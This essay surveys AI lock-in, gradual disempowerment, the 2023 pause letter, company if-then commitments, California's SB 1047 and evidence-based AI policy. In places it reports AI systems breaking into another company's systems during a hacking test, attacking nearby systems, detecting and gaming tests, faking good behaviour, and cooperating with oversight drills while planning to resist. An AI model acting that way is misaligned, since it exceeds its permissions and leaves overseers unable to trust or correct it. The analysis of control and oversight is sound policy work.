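A group that has lost influence may get it back if the world keeps changing. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill warned that the world might stop changing in the ways that matter most. He wrote that history often moves from "early plasticity" to "later rigidity", and compared it to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but which may later set. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, called this pattern contentious, along with MacAskill's claims that society is fairly malleable now and that people can shape future values.

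One of MacAskill's examples was the American Constitution, which gained eleven amendments in its first six years or so and only one in the past fifty. But the rate of amendment did not fall steadily. Americans passed no amendments between 1870 and 1913, then four by 1920, including one that gave women the vote. The record supports the idea that early choices are easier to change, but it also shows that a long period of rigidity can end.

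MacAskill thought advanced AI might make rigidity permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argued in *AGI and Lock-in* that if developers build AGI and learn to give it whatever aims they choose, a sufficiently powerful institution could then pursue the same aims for millions of years, and possibly trillions.

Such an institution would first need to keep an exact record of its aims. It could store several copies and, where they differ, use the version that most of them share. Suppose damage has a 1% chance of changing a given yes-or-no entry in any one copy, and the errors are independent. The chance that the majority is wrong is then about 0.03% with three copies and 0.001% with five. Keeping the copies in different places makes it less likely that a single earthquake or fire would destroy them all.

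The institution would also have to keep acting on those aims while its AI systems learned new things that might change their goals. It could start up an unused copy of the original system, explain the situation and ask what to do. It could also brief several copies in different ways and have them discuss the answer, to guard against a misleading explanation.

Governments have so far lost power or changed direction for reasons that AI might remove.

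| What has ended or changed governments | How advanced AI could prevent it |
|---|---|
| Invasion or influence from abroad | One power, or a lasting agreement between powers, controls the whole world |
| Leaders grow old and die | AI systems do not age, and copies can replace any that accidents destroy |
| New technology favours new values | The ruling group is too far ahead for a rival to catch up |
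| Soldiers and officials rebel | AI systems with the government's own aims do their jobs |

Ending aging may matter less than some of the other changes. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

They argued that lock-in is possible, without saying how likely it is. Setting aside the chance of meeting aliens, they thought it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They also thought people might approach lock-in gradually, first making a government stable for a few decades and later extending that to centuries. In that case, there might be no clear date when lock-in happened.

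Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubted that immortality would keep an AI system's values fixed. Companies, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change, and old software stops working properly as everything around it changes. To prevent lock-in, MacAskill wanted humanity to reflect for a long time before making any permanent choice, with limits on competition so that the most aggressive societies did not win. Hanson argued that an authority strong enough to enforce those limits would also be strong enough to lock in its own values.

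MacAskill recognized part of this difficulty and wrote that people might need to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. The copying and resetting that Finnveden and colleagues propose partly addresses Hanson's point about changing values but makes his warning about central power more serious.

Plant (2023), reviewing the book in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, doubted that this century is so special, as MacAskill himself had elsewhere. He found no convincing case in the book of anyone shaping the very distant future. Even if early campaigners had brought the end of slavery forward by 300 years, he wrote, that would be a magnificent achievement but little evidence about the next million years. The objection is stronger against claims about the past than against Finnveden and colleagues, who argue that AI would remove the causes of change that made earlier influence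 fade.

### Losing influence because nobody needs you

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that people could lose their influence permanently without any AI system seeking power. Economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. These systems also need human work and cooperation. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it, but Kulveit and colleagues think it may protect people more than their deliberate choices do.

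Workers earn wages and spend them, so companies have a reason to make what workers want. At the time, about 60% of American national income went to labour, and consumer spending was about 70% of the economy. If AI replaces most workers, they lose their wages and much of their influence over what companies produce. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that decides faster by leaving decisions to AI.

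*Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes how this might feel to the people in charge. The first companies to hand decisions to AI do well, and their competitors copy them. Later, a board tries to overrule its AI systems, and the share price collapses because the systems had the better strategy. The board still has its legal powers, but using them has become too expensive.

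States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes from AI companies to one funded by oil. Governments with oil money can pay off powerful groups and have less reason to listen to everyone else. Even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with automated police and weapons would not have to worry about such refusals.

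Culture also depends on people. Ideas have needed human followers to survive, so a belief that destroyed its followers usually died out with them. If AI systems write, recommend and discuss most of what people read, a harmful idea could spread even if it ruined the people who held it.

If the economy no longer needed workers, a healthy government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer needed them. People could still become much richer for a time. In a simplified model they include, wages rise as automation spreads and then collapse before AI can do every job, so workers who looked only at wages would get little warning.

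Co-author David Duvenaud, a computer scientist, said in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that the danger would remain even if every AI system did exactly what its operators asked. The danger therefore differs from the takeovers that worried most earlier writers, and is harder to solve by technical research alone.

### Whether owners and governments would keep control

Tom Davidson (2025) replied in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that some people would still own the companies, land and computers. These owners would receive all the income AI systems produce unless the systems earned wages, which governments could tax. Aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what its users or developers intend, could invest the owners' money and warn them if they were about to lose control.

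Davidson therefore expected a small group to become extremely powerful, and thought this about ten times more likely than everyone losing power to aligned AI. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a similar danger in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He considers it unlikely but serious. Whether power goes to a small group or to AI may make little difference to someone who owns no part of an AI company, but the two outcomes call for different remedies. Spreading ownership would help against a powerful few, but might do little if AI systems made all the decisions.

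Kulveit answered that owners keep their property only as long as a state enforces their rights. He pointed out that British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, although the king has little say over how much they collect or what they spend it on. A critic replied that the British monarchs' loss of power looked more like a violent takeover than gradual disempowerment, since one was beheaded and another overthrown.

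Another supporter of Kulveit's argument argued that people who lose their savings today can go back to work, but could not recover that way if their labour were worth nothing. Davidson also asked why the few dozen people at the top would let themselves lose control. One answer was that some of them might accept a bargain in which they stayed rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI systems could act without restriction.

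Davidson thought governments could regulate AI companies because there are only a few large ones, and governments have regained control of powerful businesses before. MacAskill had warned that the owners of AGI might become as powerful as the East India Company, which ruled large parts of India. The British government took over the company's rule in 1858, after a major rebellion. This shows that a state can take power back from a company, although the Indians under company rule did not regain control of their country. But the rebellion began among the company's own soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to remove this kind of check, so the case is weaker evidence about a company whose soldiers are machines.

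Opposition might also come much earlier. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for including the pressures that worsen the danger but not those that could slow it down. He argues that people react to what they *expect* a technology to do, much as customers can ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money. Fear of AI could therefore cause strikes, new laws or serious conflict before the technology is powerful enough to justify them. Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance, but Jedlička is right that they say more about why it might fail than how it might succeed. However, an early backlash could also produce bad laws or leave countries too divided to cooperate.

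Davidson favoured leaving most work on gradual loss of influence until later and concentrating now on sudden takeovers by AI or by small groups of people. He wrote that if influence declines slowly, people will understand the problem much better once the decline has started, and will have powerful AI to help them solve it. But the people who understand the problem by then may no longer be able to act on it. His plan also needs AI systems that are trustworthy enough to help.

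### How to tell a sudden loss from a gradual one

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, how many major company decisions AI makes, and how much money it spends without supervision. These figures would measure how much people rely on AI, but not whether they could stop. If officials overrule an AI system less often each year, they may have lost control of it, or its advice may have improved.

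Repeatedly attempting the same correction would show whether influence over AI declines with time. Suppose a government asks ten departments every year to work without their AI systems for a week, and counts how many keep their essential services running. The figures below are invented.

| Year | Gradual loss | Sudden loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 |

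In a gradual loss of influence, correcting AI systems gets harder each year even though they still follow instructions, because staff forget how to do the work and replacing the systems costs more. In a sudden loss, correction works about as well as before until the systems, or whoever controls them, refuse to cooperate, and then every department fails at once.

A falling score would be good evidence of a gradual loss, and would give the government time to retrain staff or keep some services independent of AI. A steady score would be much weaker evidence that there was no loss, because systems that planned to resist later would have good reason to cooperate with the drills. The government would need other evidence, such as tests of whether the systems behave differently when they believe nobody is watching. The drills would also not detect other points of no return, such as the worldwide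 spread of powerful chips.

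## The pause letter, if-then commitments and California's SB 1047, 2023 to 2024

Few people other than researchers discussed losing influence over AI until OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Within four months, more than a thousand people had publicly asked AI companies to stop training larger models. Over the next year and a half, companies promised to take precautions if their models became dangerous, and California's legislature tried to write similar duties into law.

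### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't quickly agree to pause. The labs would use the time to write shared safety rules with independent experts. The letter also asked governments for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters and liability for harm caused by AI. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not stop AI research in general or affect products already on the market.

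OpenAI had written that the most advanced projects might "at some point" need to seek independent review and agree to limit the growth of their training compute. The letter quoted this and added, "That point is now." In their published statements, the two sides disagreed mainly about when to slow down.

Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 or so people to sign the letter, according to Fortune (2023). So was the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, as Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* confirmed. The letter eventually had 31,810 signatures, but no leading company announced a pause, and no government imposed one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, though it went on improving GPT-4. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

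### What builds up during a pause

Some critics thought a pause would make AI more dangerous once development resumed. Companies would keep buying chips and researchers would keep finding better methods during the pause, so the first model trained afterwards might be far more capable than the last one trained before. People in the field call this build-up an overhang. A month before the letter, Altman had written that developing AGI sooner would leave less of an overhang and so probably make the transition slower. The AI researcher Nora Belrose included the overhang argument in a longer case against pausing that September.

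Suppose a company trains a new model every six months. Each time, it uses twice as many chips, and algorithmic progress makes each chip one and a half times as useful, so each model has three times the effective compute of the last. The table compares a six-month pause under different assumptions.

| Month | No pause | Pause, build-up continues | Pause, build-up slows by half | Pause, then limits lifted in steps |
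|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 18 | 27 | 27 | 13.5 | 9 |

If the build-up continues at full speed, the company catches up completely and goes from 1 to 9 in a single step. Nobody gets to study a model in between, which might have revealed a problem while it was still small. A longer pause makes the jump larger, and a two-year pause would make it 243-fold.

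Supporters of a pause can answer that companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for larger models. In the table's fourth column, the build-up during the pause is half as large, and the company stays almost four months behind where it would have been. A regulator could also lift the limit gradually, as in the last column, which keeps every step as small as before and preserves the whole delay. Even in the worst case, AI development at month 12 is no further along than it would have been without a pause, and safety researchers have had six months to work with existing models.

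The gradual approach is the best of these answers but the hardest to carry out. A company with idle chips and untested ideas could gain a large lead by cheating, so the regulator would need the strongest enforcement just when the pause was ending. It could count chips in large data centres, but monitoring ideas would be much harder. The objection is fairly weak against a six-month pause, because the jump is about as large as the one companies would have made in a year anyway. It is much stronger against a long pause that ends all at once.

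### Whether to pause early or late

People who think a pause would help may not want one immediately. Public patience and a company's lead over its rivals are limited, so a group may be able to pause only once. A later pause would let researchers study more dangerous models and use AI systems in their research. If a six-month pause later did three times as much good as one now, it would be worth waiting as long as the chance of still being able to pause was above one in three.

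Someone who expects businesses and governments to depend heavily on AI by then will think that chance is low. People might also fail to notice that the time to pause had come. An early pause could make a later one easier by giving governments practice in checking that companies comply, or harder if the public decides the first was a false alarm.

Two of the possible explanations for the letter's failure have different implications for leverage. If it came too early, because GPT-4 was not dangerous enough to justify stopping, leverage should rise as evidence of danger accumulates. OpenAI did pause some of its training in August 2026, after one of its models broke into another company's systems. If it came too late, because ChatGPT had already started a commercial race, the best time to ask would have been before 2022, when hardly anyone outside the field was listening.

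The most convincing explanation for the pause letter's failure is that any company that stopped alone would have lost ground to the others, and nobody could check that everyone had stopped. Both problems would have been just as serious two years earlier, so the date explains little. The signatories had plenty of public attention but no means of enforcement, so their failure doesn't show that leverage over AI was already low in general. It suggests that people who want the option of a pause should first build the means to verify one. Public support alone might not be enough, even though the institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence drew 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter.

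### Promises with a trigger

An if-then commitment is a promise to take specific precautions if an AI system reaches a stated capability. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, helped develop the idea in 2023. He argued for it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), using the example of the danger that AI could act as an expert adviser to someone making a biological or chemical weapon.

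His "tripwire" was a model that could give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He pictured someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A company that built such a model could release it only if determined users reliably failed to get help with such a weapon from it. The company would also have to store the model so securely that terrorists were highly unlikely to steal it. If it could do neither, it should not keep the model, which in practice means pausing development as its models approach the tripwire.

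Karnofsky thought people with very different timelines could agree to if-then commitments. Someone who expects dangerous models soon gets real precautions soon, while someone who doubts they will ever arrive has to accept little more than the tests. A company's security team also knows from the commitment what it must have ready, and roughly when. In the worked example of acting or waiting, if-then commitments keep most of the savings from waiting, make a timely signal more likely and strengthen the late response.

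The ideal test would give novices a model and see whether they could build a weapon with it, but nobody can run that test safely. Researchers can instead ask people to carry out similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute, or have a human expert stand in for a future model to learn which steps need the most help. Most tests in 2024 were questions about biology and chemistry. A model that answered badly was probably not dangerous, but one that answered well was not necessarily dangerous either.

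Anthropic published the first company framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It tied levels of capability to levels of protection, loosely modeled on the safety levels of biology laboratories. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which rated the risk of models from "low" to "critical". OpenAI would release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place, and would not develop it further if the risk was still "critical". Google DeepMind's 2024 framework listed dangerous capability levels but let the company decide case by case which safeguards they required.

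At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each company would set thresholds above which it considered a risk intolerable, and explain how it would stay below them. If it couldn't stay below them, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies were to take advice on the thresholds from their governments and others, but each company set its own, and nobody else had the power to punish it for ignoring them.

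If-then commitments are a way to prepare a reaction. They are proactive in that people write them before any harm occurs, but the expensive precautions are required only if a test result triggers them. Karnofsky warned that they suit sudden catastrophes better than dangers that build up through many small incidents. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) argued for putting early versions into use and improving them through experience, as companies do with products.

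### How a test can come too late

A trigger protects people only if it leaves enough time to build the safeguards. Suppose a company's models gain two points a month on a test of weapons knowledge, and a model that scores 60 can guide a novice. The company tests every six months and needs five months to build its safeguards. If it has promised to start building at 50, a model might score 49 in one test and its successor 61 in the next. The safeguards would then be ready only when models were scoring 71.

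Testing and building the safeguards might take eleven months, and scores could rise by 22 points in that time, so the company would have to start at a score of 38 to be sure of finishing in time. If progress were twice as fast, the company would have to start at 16. A promise to start that early would hardly differ from building the safeguards straight away, so it would no longer appeal to people who expect no danger.

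Companies struggled to keep such a margin. In October 2024 Anthropic doubled the longest interval between its full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing had left too little time to improve the tests. It also dropped a fixed safety margin, saying that nobody could yet calculate how large it should be. Both changes appear in the revision history of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

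OpenAI had a more direct experience of reacting late. In 2026 it was rewriting its safety rules after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

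### OpenAI's revisions and the Astra pause

OpenAI rewrote its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The new version covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI that speeds up AI research, and moves political persuasion to other policies. A model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards a Critical model requires.

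The new version also let OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said the company would have to announce the change, judge that it would not meaningfully raise overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Karnofsky had recommended a similar escape clause so that careful companies would not fall behind careless ones, but such a clause also allows one careless company to weaken the promises of the others.

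The Critical threshold had its first real test in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra was Critical at hacking. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required this slowdown. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covered.

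OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, the company confirmed the Critical rating and judged the new safeguards sufficient. In tests that tempted models to attack nearby systems instead of doing their task, OpenAI's previous model tried to attack them 56% of the time, and Astra never did. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

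This is the best evidence that an if-then commitment can slow a leading company and produce better safeguards, but it is weaker evidence that one can stop a company. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, but Astra did so before the update, so the company worked out the required safeguards while a valuable product was on hold. It then judged for itself whether they were good enough. OpenAI was also reacting to harm, since the break-in at Hugging Face had prompted part of the pause. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any such training run continues, and the company was still working on the rules for them.

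### Anthropic's move away from hard promises

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a passage from Anthropic's first policy that required the company to pause training if its models improved faster than its safety measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. That version took effect in May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated its third level of safeguards. It also removed the requirement that security at that level stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that very few employees could steal a model. The reasoning may be sound, but Anthropic changed the standard in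 the month it had to meet it, which makes the company hard for outsiders to trust.

The larger change came in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) listed the policy's achievements, including filters that block help with biological weapons and the adoption of similar frameworks by OpenAI and Google DeepMind within months. But other parts of the plan had failed. The company had expected rivals and governments to be persuaded to act when a model crossed a threshold, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

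Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and no single company could put some of the later safeguards in place alone. According to a RAND report, security able to stop attacks by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its main argument is that if one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, and to keep delaying while it believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors can show that they have contained the risk, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. In the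 more likely case of a close race with a careless rival, it would "strongly consider" pausing but doesn't promise to.

Anthropic replaced some hard promises with public goals, on which it grades itself, and risk reports every three to six months. It met one goal early by building an automated system to find weaknesses in its biological weapons filters, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. By July it had revised the policy four more times and twice changed its definition of the point at which AI automates AI research. It activated part of the policy in November 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

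People disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, called version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been free to revise its promises and had warned that it might do so if rivals did not make similar ones. A commenter on his post replied that the old policy had read as unconditional, and that making it conditional was a massive change. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought that Anthropic had essentially abandoned hard commitments, but that admitting this was better than silently breaking them later.

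People can also get used to a danger they once planned to treat as a trigger for action. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes commitments people might have made in 2020, such as pausing if AI systems appeared to deceive their developers or fake good behaviour. AI systems have since done such things, and development has continued. Some old triggers were probably badly chosen, though. Anthropic's first policy called for stronger safeguards if a model showed an early ability to survive and copy itself, but the company later decided that this level of ability didn't require them.

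These promises gave safety staff leverage inside their own companies, and some of what those staff built is still in use, but the promises gave much less leverage over rivals or governments. One explanation for their shortcomings is that companies made them too early, before anyone could measure the capabilities they mentioned. Better tests would help with that. Another is that companies give up more by keeping a promise as their models become more valuable, which better tests would not change. Anthropic's own account supports both explanations. The second is an example of leverage falling with time, and it suggests that a promise needs an outside enforcer before it becomes hard to keep. Karnofsky had expected voluntary promises to need regulation eventually, but in September 2024 he thought it was probably too early for governments to prescribe particular ones.

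### California's SB 1047

California had by then tried a more flexible approach. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and its final version would have required large developers to write and follow their own safety plans. It applied to models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The compute threshold was ten times the one in the EU's AI Act, and few if any models available at the time had reached it. The bill also covered companies that spent more than $10 million modifying such a model, if the modification used enough compute. Starting in 2027, a state agency could change the compute thresholds.

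Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build in a way to shut it down and write a safety plan. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits from 2026 and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, and it would have protected employees who raised concerns.

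Wiener accepted many changes, the largest in August after suggestions from Anthropic. Lawmakers dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and perjury charges for false statements about safety. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. They would still have duties before any harm occurred, but the attorney general could seek penalties only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The earlier version had allowed a lawsuit before any harm.

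Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. Musk also supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate such risks and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. All three companies had promised in Seoul to set risk thresholds and not to develop models whose risks they couldn't contain. So they objected to a state enforcing such duties, or to how this bill defined them, more than to taking precautions. Among researchers, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng warned that it would hurt open-weight models and the people who build on them.

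The state senate passed an early version in May by 32 votes to 1. The assembly passed the amended bill in late August by about three to one, and the senate approved the changes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised ones might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, whether or not the model was used in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, but he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

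The first objection is partly right, because algorithmic progress lets later developers reach the same capability with less compute. But a bill that also covered small models would have burdened the start-ups and academics whom opponents said they were protecting, and would probably have met even more resistance. The complaint about risky settings applies to systems that decide who gets a loan or a job. It is less relevant to a model that could help someone build a weapon, because that danger comes from what the model can do, wherever people use it.

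Newsom's request for more evidence supports the view that the bill came too early. If so, supporters could expect to do better later, and a year after the veto he signed SB 53, a narrower law by Wiener that relies mainly on transparency. This suggests that influence over what companies disclose survived the veto or grew, but it is weaker evidence about influence over what they may release. Others might think the bill came too late, since the companies were already rich enough to fight it and important enough to California's economy to worry a governor. Opposition did grow between May and August, but that is a very short time for an industry to become entrenched. Many opponents may have noticed the bill only once it looked likely to pass.

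The simplest explanation for the bill's failure is that it needed one person's approval and didn't get it. California's legislators can override a veto with two-thirds of each house, but they had not done so in more than forty years. For a few weeks in September, anyone who could influence Governor Newsom had far more leverage over the bill than most of the legislators who had voted on it. A different governor might have signed it, and the same campaign, at the same stage of AI development, would then look like proof that early action works.

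## Whether AI policy should wait for evidence, 2024 to 2026

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked for AI rules based on evidence. Such rules are hard to write because AI systems improve quickly and evidence about their risks comes slowly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may get stuck with rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. This resembles the Collingridge dilemma, except that the rules can become entrenched as well as the technology.

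More than 100 experts contributed to the document, which makes no policy recommendations. Its writers included Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper and Sayash Kapoor, who have each given a different answer to the dilemma elsewhere.

The argument for waiting usually assumes that people will know more later, which is only partly true of AI. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A regulator who waits two years may therefore have more incidents to study but less reliable tests. In 2025 several companies acted without waiting for proof, adding safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

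### A high standard of proof

The Stanford researcher Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued for caution about regulation in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). They wrote that if governments want a "highly committal policy", the risks used to justify it "should meet a high evidentiary standard".

Bommasani and his co-authors proposed four steps. The first was to list the ways AI could cause harm, and the second was to study the marginal risk of each, meaning the risk that AI adds to what people could already do without it. For example, if 2% of people who tried to make a certain poison succeeded with textbooks and a search engine, and 3% succeeded when they also had a chatbot, the marginal risk would be one percentage point. The third step was to list possible policies, and the last was to draw up a blueprint of which policies suit which conditions. They also called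 for incident reporting, monitoring and more research on risks.

The blueprint is the most useful of the four steps. Like if-then commitments for companies, it could settle in advance how governments should respond to particular evidence. Without one, a government that has decided to wait for evidence doesn't know when to act.

Others used similar language to oppose particular laws. Representative Zoe Lofgren and several colleagues in Congress wrote to Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new kinds of regulation until people understood what risks AI added to those of older computer systems.

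### Who produces the evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that good policy needs evidence, but argue that setting too high a standard for evidence makes it harder to get. They find the four steps easy to agree with but too vague for anyone to know when they are complete. For instance, a large database of AI risks that researchers had already built might satisfy the first step.

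Their main objection is that the existing evidence is lopsided. Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also tend to neglect harms that are hard to measure, such as subtle prejudice in a model that has learned not to insult anyone openly. And a dangerous system can have a good record until it fails. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the one in 1986 that killed its crew, and those successes helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings.

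AI companies also produce or pay for much of the research. Casper and colleagues pointed out that five of the 2024 paper's seventeen authors had business ties it did not disclose. The five included a vice-president at Meta and co-founders of several technology companies. A note later added to the paper said that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without saying which. The ties should have been disclosed, but they do not show that the paper's argument is wrong.

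Casper and colleagues also compared the debate with earlier ones over smoking and climate change. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues printed both statements beside a passage from the Lofgren letter, without naming the sources, and invited readers to guess which was about AI. They also quoted S. J. Green, who helped run British American Tobacco's campaign to delay action on smoking and later turned against it. He called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

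These parallels show that an industry can demand proof to gain time, as the lead industry did. Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the danger was real, so the parallels can't show how often such a demand is reasonable. The tobacco companies were also disputing harm their customers had already suffered, whereas nobody has observed an AI takeover. The comparison is therefore strongest for harms that AI companies could document today but choose not to.

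### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition facts on the label is process regulation. They argue that ignorance about AI can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but that it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because those rules reduce the ignorance.

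They list fifteen measures:

- Governments would set up AI institutes and require developers to register their most advanced models.
- Developers would document each model's intended uses, the computing power they have, their security and how they would shut a model down.
- Developers and independent assessors would both report on a model's risks. Developers would also publish plans for reducing those risks, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents.
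- The public would see edited versions of these documents and regulators would see all of them. Courts could compare a company's precautions with those of its rivals.
- The law would protect whistleblowers and require labels on content made by AI.

Compulsory records matter because companies have a reason not to keep them. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a possible fault may help the other side in a lawsuit. A company can no longer protect itself by staying ignorant if the law requires it to look for dangers and record them.

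In February 2025 the European Union had nine of the fifteen measures fully in place and five partly in place. Britain and Canada each had only an AI institute. None of the seven governments studied let courts compare companies' documents in this way.

Casper and colleagues answer the complaint that these measures are too burdensome by noting that the largest developers had already promised to carry out the most expensive ones. That doesn't address the burden on small companies, which is one reason to apply the rules only above a threshold of cost or training compute. Such thresholds are crude measures of danger, but a process rule that mistakenly covers a harmless model only makes the developer do some unnecessary paperwork, while a mistaken ban could take a useful product off the market.

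SB 1047 combined process rules, which required safety plans and incident reports, with a substantive ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. If Casper and colleagues are right, a lack of evidence was a reason to drop the ban and keep the rest, roughly as California did a year later with SB 53.

Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) after his veto. It counts simulations, attempts to make systems fail and experience with earlier technologies as evidence, along with observed harm. By that definition, a rule can be based on evidence before anyone has been hurt. The report also stresses the importance of using early opportunities to make policy. Officials would still have to judge how far to trust a simulation, and companies know much more about their own systems than officials do. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the danger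 of information capture, in which an industry gains control over regulators' decisions through the volume and technical complexity of the information it provides.

### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case against acting on forecasts of catastrophe. They use "normal" to mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but took decades to do it. They think people can remain in control of AI without drastic laws or a technical breakthrough.

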